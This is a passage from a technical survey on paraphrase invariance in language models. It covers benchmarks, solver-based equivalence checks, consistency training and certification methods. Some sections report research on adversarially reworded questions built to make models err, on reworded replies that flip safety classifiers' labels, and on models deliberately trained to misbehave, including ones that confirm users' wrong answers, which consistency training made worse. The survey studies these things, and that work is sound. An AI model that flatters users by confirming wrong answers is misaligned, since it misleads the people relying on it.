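To test these objections, they trained four kinds of small networks on film reviews. All four scored about 90% on ordinary reviews. They then filled in templates with known labels, such as "It is false that this horror movie is very good." Average accuracy on negations was between 40% and 48%, no better than guessing. Training networks to resist changes within a ball didn't reliably help. It raised one kind's accuracy on negations from 38% to as much as 50%, but lowered another kind's accuracy on reviews with mixed feelings from 47% to under 30%.

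BERT, a larger model pretrained on a lot of other text, also scored 90% on ordinary reviews but got 79% of the negations right. These models are old, and current ones probably make few errors on such sentences. The comparison still shows that two models with the same score on a standard test can differ greatly on one kind of rewording.

### Instructions that should have the same result

A task-based definition works better when a program can check the outcome. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tests agents, language models that carry out tasks using tools such as a calendar or a booking system. It treats two instructions as equivalent if they should leave the system in the same final state. In one task, an agent has to book Bob the cheapest flight from London to Paris. The system lists BA-200 at 500 and AA-500 at 300. The agent succeeds if Bob ends up with a confirmed reservation on AA-500,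 regardless of the steps it took or what it wrote to the user.

This relation includes many changes that a strict reader wouldn't call paraphrases. Gupta's list covers adding irrelevant information, having users correct themselves partway through, and writing "tomorrow" instead of a date (which means the same thing only if the user writes the day before). People do write to agents in these ways, so the broader relation is useful.

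Comparing results can also make two instructions look equivalent by coincidence. "Book the cheapest flight" and "Book AA-500" should have the same result while AA-500 is the cheapest flight, but not if the price of BA-200 drops to 200 and makes it the cheapest. Requiring the same result from every starting state would distinguish them. For questions in general, checking this requirement depends on imagining situations, but for a small booking system, a tester can generate new price lists and run both instructions on each.

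The check tests only the conditions written into it, so an agent that booked Bob on both flights would pass the check for AA-500. Gupta's formula requires only that the two runs both succeed or both fail, so an agent that never books anything satisfies it.

Agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original instructions and 88.1% with the most heavily altered ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 95.0% and 88.8%. Both models are old, and the test covered only 20 tasks. Gemini's percentages match 155 and 141 successes out of 160 runs, a drop of 14 runs. The heavily altered instructions mixed paraphrases with distractions and corrections, so it is unclear how much paraphrasing alone contributed to the drop.

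### Starting from a formula

Another way to get an exact relation is to start with a formal object, such as a database query, a logical formula or a fact triple like (*Middlemarch*, author, George Eliot), and have a language model write several wordings of it. All wordings of the same object then count as equivalent by construction.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers*, define this relation using an ideal parser o, which translates any text into its correct logical form. Two texts x and y are equivalent if o(x) = o(y). Since no such parser exists, they had three crowdworkers judge whether altered questions about geography, flights and jobs kept their original meaning. They kept an alteration if at least two agreed that it did, which left 83% of word substitutions, 82% of back-translations and 61% of reorderings. At least one doubtful case, "in s0,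 the lowest point in mississippi," passed this check. On the remaining reordered geography questions, the accuracy of the best of three parsers from that time fell from 91% to 49%.

Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, worked in the other direction, from queries in SQL, the standard database language, to questions. They took 1,000 queries from the Spider collection. For each query, a model wrote ten questions that the query would answer. The same model then translated each question back into SQL, and a translation counted as correct if it returned the same result as the original query.

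| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Accuracy on generated questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.5% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% | 42.5% |

The smallest model lost the most, 20 points, but it was answering questions it had written itself, so the drop may partly reflect worse writing. On a second collection, BIRD, Llama 3.3 70B's losses were much smaller, and its accuracy on some types of query rose slightly.

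Some published examples change the meaning of the source question. One question asks for the maker of the earliest car and the year it was produced, but the generated versions ask only for the maker. A model that answers them correctly returns one column instead of two and is marked wrong. Another question asks which grade has the most students, and one rewording asks which grade "the majority" are in, though the largest grade may contain only 30% of them. Safarzadeh and colleagues estimate that over 98% of the generated questions are reliable, but their estimate depends on a sentence-embedding similarity cutoff of 0.6. Similarity can easily stay high when a rewording drops a column.

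Faulty questions may explain much of the drop. For Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy fell by 28 points on queries that sort their results and by only 5 points on the others. Questions about the earliest car or the largest grade usually require sorting, so faults like those in the examples may be common among the sorting queries.

In another example, the original question is about "stations" and the generated ones are about "stadiums," presumably because the database contains stadiums. The generated questions probably match the query better than the original does.

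*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) defines the scoring method, execution accuracy, as counting a query correct if it returns the same result as the reference query on the database. Here too, different queries can return the same result by coincidence, just as unrelated questions can share an answer. Running both queries on several databases would catch many such cases.

A formal source does make the rewordings easier to check. For *SQLStructEval* (2026), researchers read each rewording and rejected any that changed the requested columns, conditions, comparisons, sorting or limits. This checklist comes from the query and would have caught the missing year. Checking ten wordings against the query also takes only ten comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 45. Errors can't build up along a chain of rewordings, because each one is compared with the same query. But if a checker accepts small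 deviations from the query, two accepted wordings can deviate in opposite directions and differ from each other by twice as much.

### Generated wordings can be easier

Wordings derived from a formula may follow its structure more closely than anything a person would type. This probably explains some odd results in Moore and Shah's *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025). Autoformalization means translating mathematics from ordinary language into a language a computer can check. Moore and Shah took formal statements from two collections, had two models describe them in words, and had both models translate the descriptions back.

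New wordings often raised the scores. The share of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first attempts in the language Lean 4 that compiled, meaning that Lean accepted them as well formed, rose from 37.5% with the original wordings to 47.2% with descriptions Claude had written itself. GPT-4o-mini's rate, however, fell from 9.7% to about 7%.

Neither of the study's scores measures equivalence. One checks whether a statement compiles, but a statement can compile and still express the wrong theorem. The other, BLEU, counts overlapping sequences of words and symbols, so it can penalize a correct translation that uses different notation. The study shows that wording affects the output, but not how often it changes which theorem the output states.

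### Letting a solver compare the translations

Logic offers a better comparison, because a tester could translate two wordings into formulas and use a solver to check whether they are equivalent. A solver is a program that searches for values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. To compare formulas a and b, it looks for a case where a is true and b is false, then for the reverse. If neither case exists, the formulas are equivalent.

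In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) use this check to find ambiguity. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine five times, with some randomness, and used a solver to compare the results. For twelve requirements, the translations weren't all equivalent. For example, one requirement covered flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and the next covered "200 to 400 mL/min," and the translations differed in how they treated a rate of exactly 200. The solver reports such a case whenever it finds a difference, and a model used these cases to rewrite the twelve requirements. All five translations of each rewritten requirement were then equivalent.

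A specific case where two replies differ is more useful to a tester than a similarity score. Suppose one reply reads "Wait at least ten hours" and another reads "Don't drink within ten hours." A solver might report that they differ for someone who waits exactly ten hours. The tester can see that this difference doesn't matter, whereas a similarity score of 0.93 wouldn't identify the difference. AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckTranslationAmbiguousFinding* describes a similar feature in a service Amazon sells. When text has several valid logical readings, the service returns a warning that lists the readings and up to two scenarios where they differ.

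Texts with several readings raise the chain problem again. *FOL-Proof* (2026) uses a grammar to find a sentence's possible readings and accepts a model's translation if it is equivalent to at least one of them. This rule is sensible for checking translations, but if a tester counted two questions as paraphrases whenever they shared a reading, "How long should I leave between ibuprofen and alcohol?" would match both the question about drinking after taking the pill and the question about taking the pill after drinking. Sharing a reading is therefore only a tolerance relation. Requiring the same set of readings would give an equivalence relation, but it would separate the ambiguous question from both of the clear ones.

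### The symbols have to match

A solver can compare two formulas only if they use the same symbols. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) states this condition. If a model translates "student" as Student(x) in one sentence and "pupil" as Pupil(x) in another, the solver treats the two predicates as unrelated.

Models do this often. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, reworded logic problems so that the same idea appeared under different names. A model translated each problem, and a solver worked out the answer. GPT-4's average accuracy over six test settings fell from 88% to 57%. When GPT-4 had to keep a table of which expressions shared a symbol, it recovered to 81%, so inconsistent symbols probably caused most of the loss. (The paper's text gives an overall fall from 51% to 24%, which doesn't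 fit its own table of results.)

Sometimes the translations differ in more than variable names. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025) prints four translations of a question about whether more people are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. One assumes at least a million relatives for Khan and at most half a million for Caesar, and another assigns them 16 and 1. Renaming the variables wouldn't make these equivalent, because the programs contain different made-up facts.

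Hall and Eiers avoid the problem by giving the model a fixed list of 85 variables, such as whether an alarm is active. This makes it possible to compare whole sentences exactly using logic. But whoever writes the list must first decide which expressions refer to the same thing, and Quine thought nobody could define this kind of synonymy.

### What the formula leaves out

Two wordings can translate into equivalent logic because the formalism can't express their difference. To test their system, Hall and Eiers planted a fault, such as a changed threshold, in the wording of each of the 64 requirements. The solver detected 63 of the faults. It missed the other because the available variables couldn't distinguish the faulty wording from the original.

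Their formulas also describe only the machine's current state, so "stops and remains stopped" is hard to distinguish from "stops." A similar formalism might represent the ibuprofen questions with one variable for having taken the pill and another for having drunk alcohol. A solver would then prove questions 1 and 6 equivalent. A logic that includes time could separate them, but only if someone realized beforehand that order matters. Many requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, have no useful formula.

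Even within a suitable formalism, nobody can prove that a formula is faithful to a sentence. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) proposes a mechanical test of whether the two match, but calls it an approximation and notes that a sentence may have no single formal counterpart. Published data can also be ambiguous and inconsistent. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which compares temporal formulas from several generators, removed 48% of the benchmark data for these reasons.

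Agreement between translations is only limited evidence that they are faithful to the original. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, translate a statement into logic, back into words and into logic again, then check whether the two formulas are equivalent. They treat equivalence as evidence of faithfulness, and the check catches errors that occur in only one step. But suppose the first translation of "Wait ten hours after regular doses" drops the word "regular." The sentence translated back from it won't contain the word either, so the second formula will match the first. A person comparing the formula with the original sentence could notice the missing word.

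## What do models learn when trained on automatic paraphrases?

Developers can use rewordings to train a model as well as to test it. The simplest method is to take a question x with a known answer y, reword it as x′, and train the model to give the answer y to x′ as well. Training minimizes −log p(y | x′), where p(y | x′) is the probability that the model answers y when asked x′.

The other usual method adds a penalty for answering the two wordings differently:

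L = accuracy loss + μ × d(p(· | x), p(· | x′))

Here d is the distance between the model's two answer distributions, and μ is the weight of the penalty. *Position* (2026) recommends adding a term like this because ordinary training scores each output separately, while consistency is a relation between outputs. Developers can apply the penalty to questions whose answers nobody knows, but a model trained on the penalty alone could minimize it by giving the same answer to every question.

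### A perfect score for a constant answer

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) gives the general form of the penalty as the average distance d between a model's outputs under two perturbations. A model that gives every input the same distribution c gets the lowest possible penalty, because d(c, c) = 0 for every pair and a distance is never negative. A model that answers every wording correctly also scores zero, so the penalty alone does not favor it over the constant model.

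Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, ran into this with MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images. On one image it answered a confident yes to "Is there pleural effusion?" and a hesitant no to "Is pleural fluid present?" Their penalty was the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence:

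d(p, q) = ½ Σ [p(a) − q(a)] × log(p(a) / q(a))

After training on this penalty alone, the model answered "Yes" to every question and its accuracy fell to chance. After training with an added accuracy term, rewording reversed its answer on 4.4% of 158 questions, down from 14.6%. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of about three questions.

A similar collapse can occur when developers reward a model for agreeing with itself across repeated attempts at the same question. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a small Qwen model trained this way on 64 multiple-choice questions mostly settled on the same letter for all of them, although the reward never compared answers to different questions.

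An accuracy term closes the loophole, but faulty paraphrases still do harm. Suppose a paraphraser turns the question about drinking after ibuprofen (10 hours) into the one about taking ibuprofen after drinking (24 hours), and these are the only two possible answers. Even if the accuracy term uses the right answer for each question, adding the penalty above with equal weight pulls the two answer distributions together, so the total loss is lowest when the model answers each question correctly only about 67% of the time. The first training method is worse here because it teaches the model that 10 hours is the right answer to both questions.

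### Choosing a target without labels

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) applied the penalty to guard models, which are classifiers that check whether another model's reply is safe. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, so it labeled the second refusal unsafe.

A small Qwen model reworded replies and judged whether each rewording kept the meaning. The guard model was then trained to move all its scores for a set of rewordings toward one target, computed from those scores without human labels.

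The mean score across paraphrases is the obvious training target, but it can make a classifier call more of them safe. If five wordings score 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.95, the mean is 0.51, so training would push the classifier to call all five safe when it had called three of them unsafe. Pinneri and Louizos found that averaging tended to raise scores. It produced very few label changes, partly because the models became biased toward calling everything safe, and accuracy on a separate safety test fell.

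Their alternative sets the target according to which way the scores are skewed. If a few wordings score much higher than the rest, as in this example, the target is low, such as the 25th percentile (here 0.2). If a few score much lower, the target is high. With this rule, accuracy rose by 1 to 3 points for five of the six guard models and barely changed for the sixth. The average rate of label changes fell by between 45% and 81%.

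That average looks more impressive than it is because it gives equal weight to replies the model originally rated unsafe, ambiguous and safe. Before training, rewording changed the label of fewer than 1% of the confidently safe replies, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the unsafe and ambiguous ones.

Pinneri and Louizos also tested the models on styles not seen in training, such as legalese and pirate talk. They concluded that the gains carried over, but their figures are mixed. For the larger Llama Guard model, label changes fell from 58% to 37% among confidently unsafe replies but rose from 6% to 10% among confidently safe ones. For the larger Granite Guardian model, label changes among confidently safe replies also rose, from 19% to 27%.

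### Training on questions chosen because a model failed

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) built a set of multiple-choice questions to expose inconsistency. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each reworded questions from four existing benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B then answered the original and both paraphrases, each with the answer options in eight different orders. Choi kept a question if Llama got all eight orders right for only one or two of the three wordings.

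The consistency score, XParaCon, starts with a model's accuracy on each wording of a question, takes the standard deviation of the three accuracies, and averages this over all questions:

XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation)

Higher scores mean more consistent accuracy. A model that always picked the first option would have the same accuracy on every wording, so its score would be infinite.

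Choi trained three small models to restate each question, paraphrase it and check that the same option still fits before answering. On general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 2.186 to 2.629, which means the average standard deviation fell from about 22 percentage points to 16.

Some of this gain may come from the choice of questions. Llama-3.1-8B started with the lowest score of the ten models tested because Choi had selected questions on which it was inconsistent. Almost any change to the model would probably make it more consistent on some of them. The other two models, which were not used to select the questions, improved less (from about 16 points to 14 and from 14 to 13).

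On mathematics, Llama became more consistent, but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%. Mistral-7B became more accurate but slightly less consistent, and only Qwen3-4B improved on both measures.

### Searching for harder rewordings

Ordinary paraphrases may be too easy to teach a model much. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, therefore trained a paraphraser to find wordings that cause factual errors. The paraphraser received a reward only if DeepSeek-V3 judged that the new wording kept the meaning and a small Qwen model answered the original correctly but the new wording incorrectly. The reward was larger for wordings that differed more from the other candidates.

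The resulting questions caused errors in much stronger models too. Of the SimpleQuestions items GPT-5 had originally answered correctly, it got 9.9% wrong after one rewording and 26.0% wrong after at least one of five. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 6.2% and 14.6%.

However, a paraphraser trained in this way can also earn its reward by changing the meaning in ways the judge misses. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87% of the rewordings of TruthfulQA questions, while people accepted 83% in a smaller sample. At those rates, at least about one in 20 accepted rewordings is faulty, which could account for much of GPT-5's 6.2%. The prompt suggested double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language, so the rates are weak evidence about questions that people normally type.

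Yu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on the rewordings with the correct answers. On new SimpleQuestions items, each reworded up to eight times, the results were:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average accuracy over all wordings | 21.2% | 26.4% |
| Correct on all wordings | 6.1% | 16.9% |
| Correct on at least one wording | 38.3% | 35.4% |

The model became much more consistent, with mixed results on 18.5% of questions, down from 32.2%. But it also got a few more questions wrong in every wording. Yu and colleagues think the model got better at using facts it had already learned. That is plausible, but they compare the trained model only with the untrained one, and training on the original questions might have produced some of the same improvement.

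### A robot that knew ten sentences

In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) included the missing control. They studied policies, models that turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. The developers of one policy, OpenVLA, had trained it on only ten instructions for each set of tasks. One instruction was to find a black bowl between a plate and a ramekin and put it on the plate.

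Claude Opus 5 reworded the instructions. One rewording began with the plate and described it as the place where the bowl "needs to go." A single rewording lowered OpenVLA's success rate from 85.6% to 47.6%, a loss of 38 points. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the rate by about 15 points, and restructuring the sentence lowered it by 48. The loss was still about 36 points on rewordings that one of the researchers had judged equivalent, so faulty rewordings don't explain it.

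Li and colleagues then trained OpenVLA further on its original demonstrations, with the same movements but 210 reworded instructions. A control policy received the same amount of training on the original instructions. Each policy attempted 250 episodes per condition:

| Policy | Original instruction | Reworded | Reworded in a new style | Another task's instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
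| Before further training | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% | 2.4% |
| Trained on rewordings | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% | 2.8% |
| Control | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% | not tested |

Rewording the instructions now raised the success rate by 2 points for the policy trained on rewordings and lowered it by 32 points for the control, compared with each policy's own success on the original instructions. In a second training run, the changes were −2 and −37 points. The difference must therefore come from the variety of instructions rather than the extra training. The benefit also extended to a more conversational style that the policy had never seen, although a language model wrote those rewordings too.

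Adding an explicit penalty made no measurable difference. The policy succeeded on 81.6% of reworded instructions with the penalty and 83.6% when trained on rewordings alone. Training the policy to produce the same correct movement for every wording already makes its outputs similar.

### Why voting didn't help

Retraining might seem unnecessary if a robot could reword each instruction several times and take a vote. Movements are lists of numbers that rarely match exactly, so Li and colleagues had the robot carry out the proposed movement with the smallest total distance to the others. They tried this with the original OpenVLA policy:

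| Movements the robot chose from | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Original instruction, no vote | 85.6% |
| One rewording, no vote | 47.6% |
| Three rewordings | 53.2% |
| Original instruction and three rewordings | 68.8% |
| Four random samples from one rewording | 58.0% |
| Four random samples from the original | 86.4% |

To explain this, they split a movement into the correct movement, a systematic error b caused by the wording, and random noise. If K wordings share the same systematic error and have independent noise with variance v, the expected squared error of their average is

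b² + v/K

Voting reduces the second term but not the first. With b² = 9 and v = 4, the expected squared error is 13 for one wording and 10 for four, and adding more wordings never brings it below 9. The robot chose one of the proposed movements instead of averaging them, but the same problem applied. If wordings cause errors in different directions, some of them cancel, but in this experiment most of the loss remained.

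Voting with the original instruction and its rewordings worked less well than using the original alone, because the rewordings often outvoted it. Choosing the rewording with the highest policy confidence raised success only to 57.6%.

Language models are trained on many phrasings of most requests, so voting may work better for them. For example, voting across languages recovered some facts that a model did not give when asked directly.

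### Was the robot still listening?

A policy that ignored its instructions would also be unaffected by rewording. To test for this, Li and colleagues gave the robot an instruction for another task in the same set but measured success on the original task. A high success rate would mean that the policy could infer its task from the scene alone.

They measure reliance on the instruction as

(success with the right instruction − success with the wrong one) / success with the right instruction

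For OpenVLA this was 97% both before and after training on rewordings. So the policy hadn't learned to ignore language altogether.

The same check gave a very different result for OpenVLA-OFT, a stronger policy. On one set of tasks, it succeeded 98.0% of the time with the right instruction and 96.4% with the wrong one, so its reliance on the instruction was about 2%. Rewording barely affected it there, but only because it hardly relied on the instruction. On another set, where only the instruction identified the task, its reliance was 100% and rewording lowered its success rate by 10 points.

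However, a wrong instruction for a quite different task is easy to notice, so a policy might pass this check and still miss smaller changes. The faulty rewordings provide some evidence of this. When the researcher who checked the rewordings judged that one had changed the task, the control's success on the original task fell by 40 points, while the success of the policy trained on rewordings fell by only 2.

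That could mean the trained policy had learned to overlook real changes to the task, which would be unsurprising because its training paired these same rewordings with the original movements. But one person assigned the labels and may have been too strict about how an instruction identified a bowl. Li and colleagues therefore leave the question open.

### Fickle and obstinate models

A model is over-invariant when it gives the same output to inputs whose meanings differ enough to require different outputs. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in image classifiers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They made small changes that altered what an image showed but didn't change the classifier's label. They found that training a classifier to ignore harmless changes can make it miss more of the changes that matter.

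This happens because a harmless change can lie farther from the original than a harmful one, which is also why a single distance limit failed for sentence embeddings.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, looked for the same problem in text. They call a model fickle if it changes its label when it shouldn't, and obstinate if it keeps its label when it should change it. In one example, a classifier labeled "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" a duplicate of a similar question, and it became more confident in that label when "difference" was replaced with "sameness."

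In one experiment, BERT was trained on an entailment task with words randomly replaced by near neighbors. This training reduced the share of cases in which an attacker could change the model's label with synonyms from 36% to 11%. But it also increased the share in which replacing a word with its antonym failed to change the label, from 56% to 63%.

Their remedy uses both kinds of edit. It pulls a sentence's internal representation toward that of a version with synonyms and pushes it away from one with an antonym:

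α × d(x, synonym version) + β × max(0, m − d(x, antonym version))

The second term is zero once the antonym version is at least m away. This reduced the antonym failures to about 35% and the synonym failures to about 27%. Both rates are lower than with ordinary training, although the first method still had a much lower failure rate on synonyms.

There is less direct evidence on current language models than on BERT. Africa and Mani tested seven kinds of consistency training on 108 models that they had trained to misbehave. One group of models confirmed users' answers to arithmetic problems even when the answers were wrong, which is a form of over-invariance because right and wrong answers get the same reply. All seven methods made this worse more often than better.

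But most of those methods didn't use paraphrases, and the same training usually reduced some other kinds of misbehavior. Much of the reduction seems to come from training models on their own outputs, whether or not those outputs agree with each other. Kaliutau's experiment gives more direct evidence. Recent models often missed the planted changes in meaning, though the experiment didn't test whether consistency training makes this worse.

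### Testing for both errors

A tester who reports only how often answers stay the same after rewording can't distinguish a model that understands the questions from one that ignores them. Each set of rewordings therefore needs a matching set of small edits that change the right answer. For example, a tester could pair a rewording of the question about drinking after ibuprofen that doesn't change the right answer with the question about taking ibuprofen after drinking, which uses nearly the same words.

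Let R be the chance that the answer stays the same after a harmless rewording, and S the chance that it changes after an edit that should change it. If a model ignores the question and gives answer a with probability p(a), then

R = Σ p(a)² and S = 1 − Σ p(a)²

so R + S − 1 = 0. A model that always says "yes" has R = 1 and S = 0, and one that flips a coin has 0.5 for both, but each gets zero on the combined score. A model that gets every question right scores 1. Like other metamorphic tests, this one needs no answer key, but a tester who knows the answers should check them too, because a model can change its answer to another wrong one.

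*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses a paired test of this kind on school mathematics problems. It changes a single number in each problem so that the old answer is wrong, then measures how often a model still gives that answer. It also rewords each problem without changing any numbers and measures how often the model answers correctly.

Paraphrases and edits that change the meaning should also be about the same size. Otherwise a model could do well by keeping its answer after small edits and changing it after large ones. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) avoids this by pairing small paraphrases with one-word edits that change the meaning, such as asking about the "sleeping" instead of the "hunting" behavior of cats.

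Edits that are supposed to change the answer can be faulty too. In an example from Chen and colleagues, replacing "great" with "bad" in "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" makes the sentence odd, but it still supports the conclusion that "we should have some outdoor activities," so a model is right to keep its original label. Chen and colleagues also trained and tested their remedy on the same kind of edit, swapping words for antonyms from a dictionary. A model that had learned to react to those words could still miss a changed dose or a reversed order of events, so testers need some kinds of edits that the developers didn't use in training.

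## What can be proved or certified about paraphrase invariance?

A test that finds no violation doesn't prove that there are none. For some small networks, a verification program can either produce a violating pair or prove that none exists.

### Checking two copies at once

Most verification programs analyze one run of a network at a time, but a violation of a 2-safety property involves two runs. The usual solution is self-composition, which joins two copies of the network into one larger network whose input is a pair (x, x′). A single run of the larger network is then equivalent to a pair of runs of the original.

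Athavale and colleagues did this with a verification program called Marabou. They duplicated every variable and constraint that describes the network, then searched for a pair that meets three conditions:

- x and x′ are close enough to count as related.
- The network's confidence in its label for x is above a threshold κ.
- The network gives x and x′ different labels.

The network violates the requirement if Marabou finds such a pair, and satisfies it for every pair of inputs if Marabou proves that none exists. The threshold lets labels change where the network's confidence is low, much as abstention did in Leino and colleagues' method.

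The four networks in the study had at most 50 neurons each and classified rows of data about people, such as loan applicants. Most queries took less than a minute. The slowest was about a network that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Marabou took almost three hours to prove that changing a defendant's ethnicity never changes a prediction the network makes with more than 99.9% confidence. At a lower confidence threshold, it took under half a minute to find a counterexample, in which changing the ethnicity changed a prediction made with 96.9% confidence.

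Language models are far larger, and they also have too many possible outputs for this method. Marabou can't exactly represent the step that turns a network's scores into probabilities, so Athavale and colleagues approximate it. Apart from a small constant, the largest possible error in the confidence for n outputs is

(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)²

This is 0 for two outputs and 0.17 for three. It is 0.99 for a language model that chooses among 100,000 words and word fragments, so the approximation would give almost no information about the model's confidence.

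Boetius and Leue propose a more general construction with two extra hand-designed networks. The first generates exactly the pairs the precondition allows. For nearby images, it adds a small shift to an image. The second checks whether the two outputs meet the requirement. Boetius and Leue prove that verifying the combined network is equivalent to verifying the original requirement, but they ran no experiments, so they haven't shown that the method works on a network of any particular size.

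The obstacle for paraphrases is the first extra network, which would have to generate every pair of paraphrases and nothing else. Anyone who could build it would already have a formal definition of P. A paraphraser could replace it, but the proof would then cover only the pairs that the paraphraser can produce, including the faulty ones.

Proofs of this kind also usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes work that found counterexamples to properties verifiers had "proved," because the proofs didn't account for rounding in the running network.

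### Certified synonym swaps

A tester can define a formal relation by listing synonyms for each word instead of trying to cover paraphrase in general. Two texts are related if replacing words with their listed synonyms turns one into the other. In 2019, two research groups used such lists to prove that some text classifiers would keep the same label when words were replaced this way.

With eight synonyms per word, a 20-word review has 9²⁰ variants, or more than 10¹⁹. That is too many to run, so the researchers used interval bound propagation. They took the range of numbers that covers each word and its synonyms, and calculated lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. If the lower bound on the right label's score is above the upper bound on every other label's score, all the variants get the right label. The calculated ranges are often wider than the real ones, so the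 method can fail to certify a review even when all its variants get the right label.

This line of work still uses small networks. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, trained two kinds of network to limit how sharply their outputs can change when a word's embedding changes. One of them classified 88.4% of film reviews correctly. Of 1,000 reviews that it had classified correctly, 86.1% kept the right label when an attacker swapped synonyms, compared with 0.2% for a network with ordinary training. The paper calls such figures certified accuracy, but they are test results, and a failed attack doesn't prove that every variant is safe.

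For larger models, researchers have turned to voting. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, made 1,000 altered copies of each text by replacing randomly chosen words, asked GPT-3.5 about each copy and took the most common answer. If two texts of n words differ in d places, and each copy keeps s of the original words, the difference disappears from a copy with probability

C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

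where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. Suppose each copy keeps 2 words out of 20. A one-word difference disappears from 90% of copies, so it can change an answer's share of the vote by at most 10 points. An answer that leads by more than 20 points is therefore safe.

Using a version of this argument, they report that the winning answer survives an average of 1.58 changed words in film reviews and 1.16 in school mathematics problems. There are two reasons to doubt these figures. The difference disappears only if the replacement doesn't depend on the word it replaces. A synonym does depend on it, so the proof doesn't seem to cover the method as they ran it. The guarantee is also supposed to hold for any replacement, including "five" with "six" in a mathematics problem, so a system that had it would be over-invariant. Even a sound certificate would apply to the vote and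 not to GPT-3.5's reply to an ordinary question.

Synonym lists also leave out most of what makes rewording difficult. They keep the number and order of words fixed, so they can't turn "Can I take ibuprofen with alcohol?" into "Can I have alcohol with ibuprofen?" or into the question about drinking after taking it. In the robot experiment, restructuring an instruction did far more harm than replacing its words with synonyms.

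### Certifying by sampling

A tester who can't check every pair can still estimate how often violations occur. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for this. A Lumos program defines a probability distribution over prompts, samples from it, runs the model on the samples and has a judge mark each result as acceptable or not. It then calculates a range for the probability of an acceptable result.

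In one example, they showed Qwen2-VL, a model that takes images as input, 200 simulated driving scenes in heavy rain and asked whether a right turn was possible. It was possible in every scene, but the model answered correctly only 6% of the time. The 95% interval for its success rate was 3% to 10%.

Lumos programs can also compare two runs. Another example gives a model two prompts that differ only in whether they mention a male or a female engineer, and a classifier judges whether the replies show bias. A program for paraphrase invariance could work in a similar way:

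1. Draw a question at random from a list.
2. Have a paraphraser reword it.
3. If the filter rejects the rewording, go back to step 1.
4. Run the model on both wordings in separate sessions.
5. Have a judge decide whether the two answers are equivalent.
6. Repeat until there are n accepted pairs, then calculate the interval.

The statistics are valid only if the tools keep no state between runs and don't change during the test. Meeting these conditions doesn't make the rewordings correct. Lumos lets a program call a paraphraser, but it checks only that the result is text.

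### 300 pairs and no violation

Lumos usually calculates its range with the Clopper–Pearson method. For k violations in n independent pairs, the one-sided 95% upper bound is the violation rate p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer violations is exactly 5%. With no violations, this means

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 pairs, p is 0.99%, or about 1%. If the true rate were higher than this, a run of 300 pairs without a violation would happen less than 5% of the time. The bound falls roughly in proportion to the number of pairs:

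| Independent pairs, no violations | Upper bound on the violation rate |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

A single violation in 300 pairs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The bound assumes that the pairs are independent. Suppose a tester draws 30 questions and rewords each one ten times. If a model tends to handle all the rewordings of a question in the same way, the 300 pairs may give little more evidence than 30 independent pairs, and the bound could be close to 9.5%. Drawing a new question for each pair avoids this problem.

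Choosing which results to publish also breaks the guarantee. A model with a true rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of a clean run. A developer who tests 20 such models, or the same model 20 times with new pairs, has a 63% chance of getting at least one clean run.

Even a statistically valid bound applies only to pairs sampled from the tester's list, with the same paraphraser, filter and judge. If the judge detects only three quarters of real violations, a bound of 0.99% on recorded violations becomes 1.3% for real ones. Neither figure includes violations on pairs that the filter rejected.

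If some of the accepted rewordings are faulty, a perfect score can partly reflect mistakes. At a 5% fault rate, about 15 of the 300 accepted pairs contain two different questions. Some of those questions may still share an answer. But if most don't, a model with no violations has missed differences that should have changed its answers, and these mistakes count in its favor.

### From the paraphraser to real users

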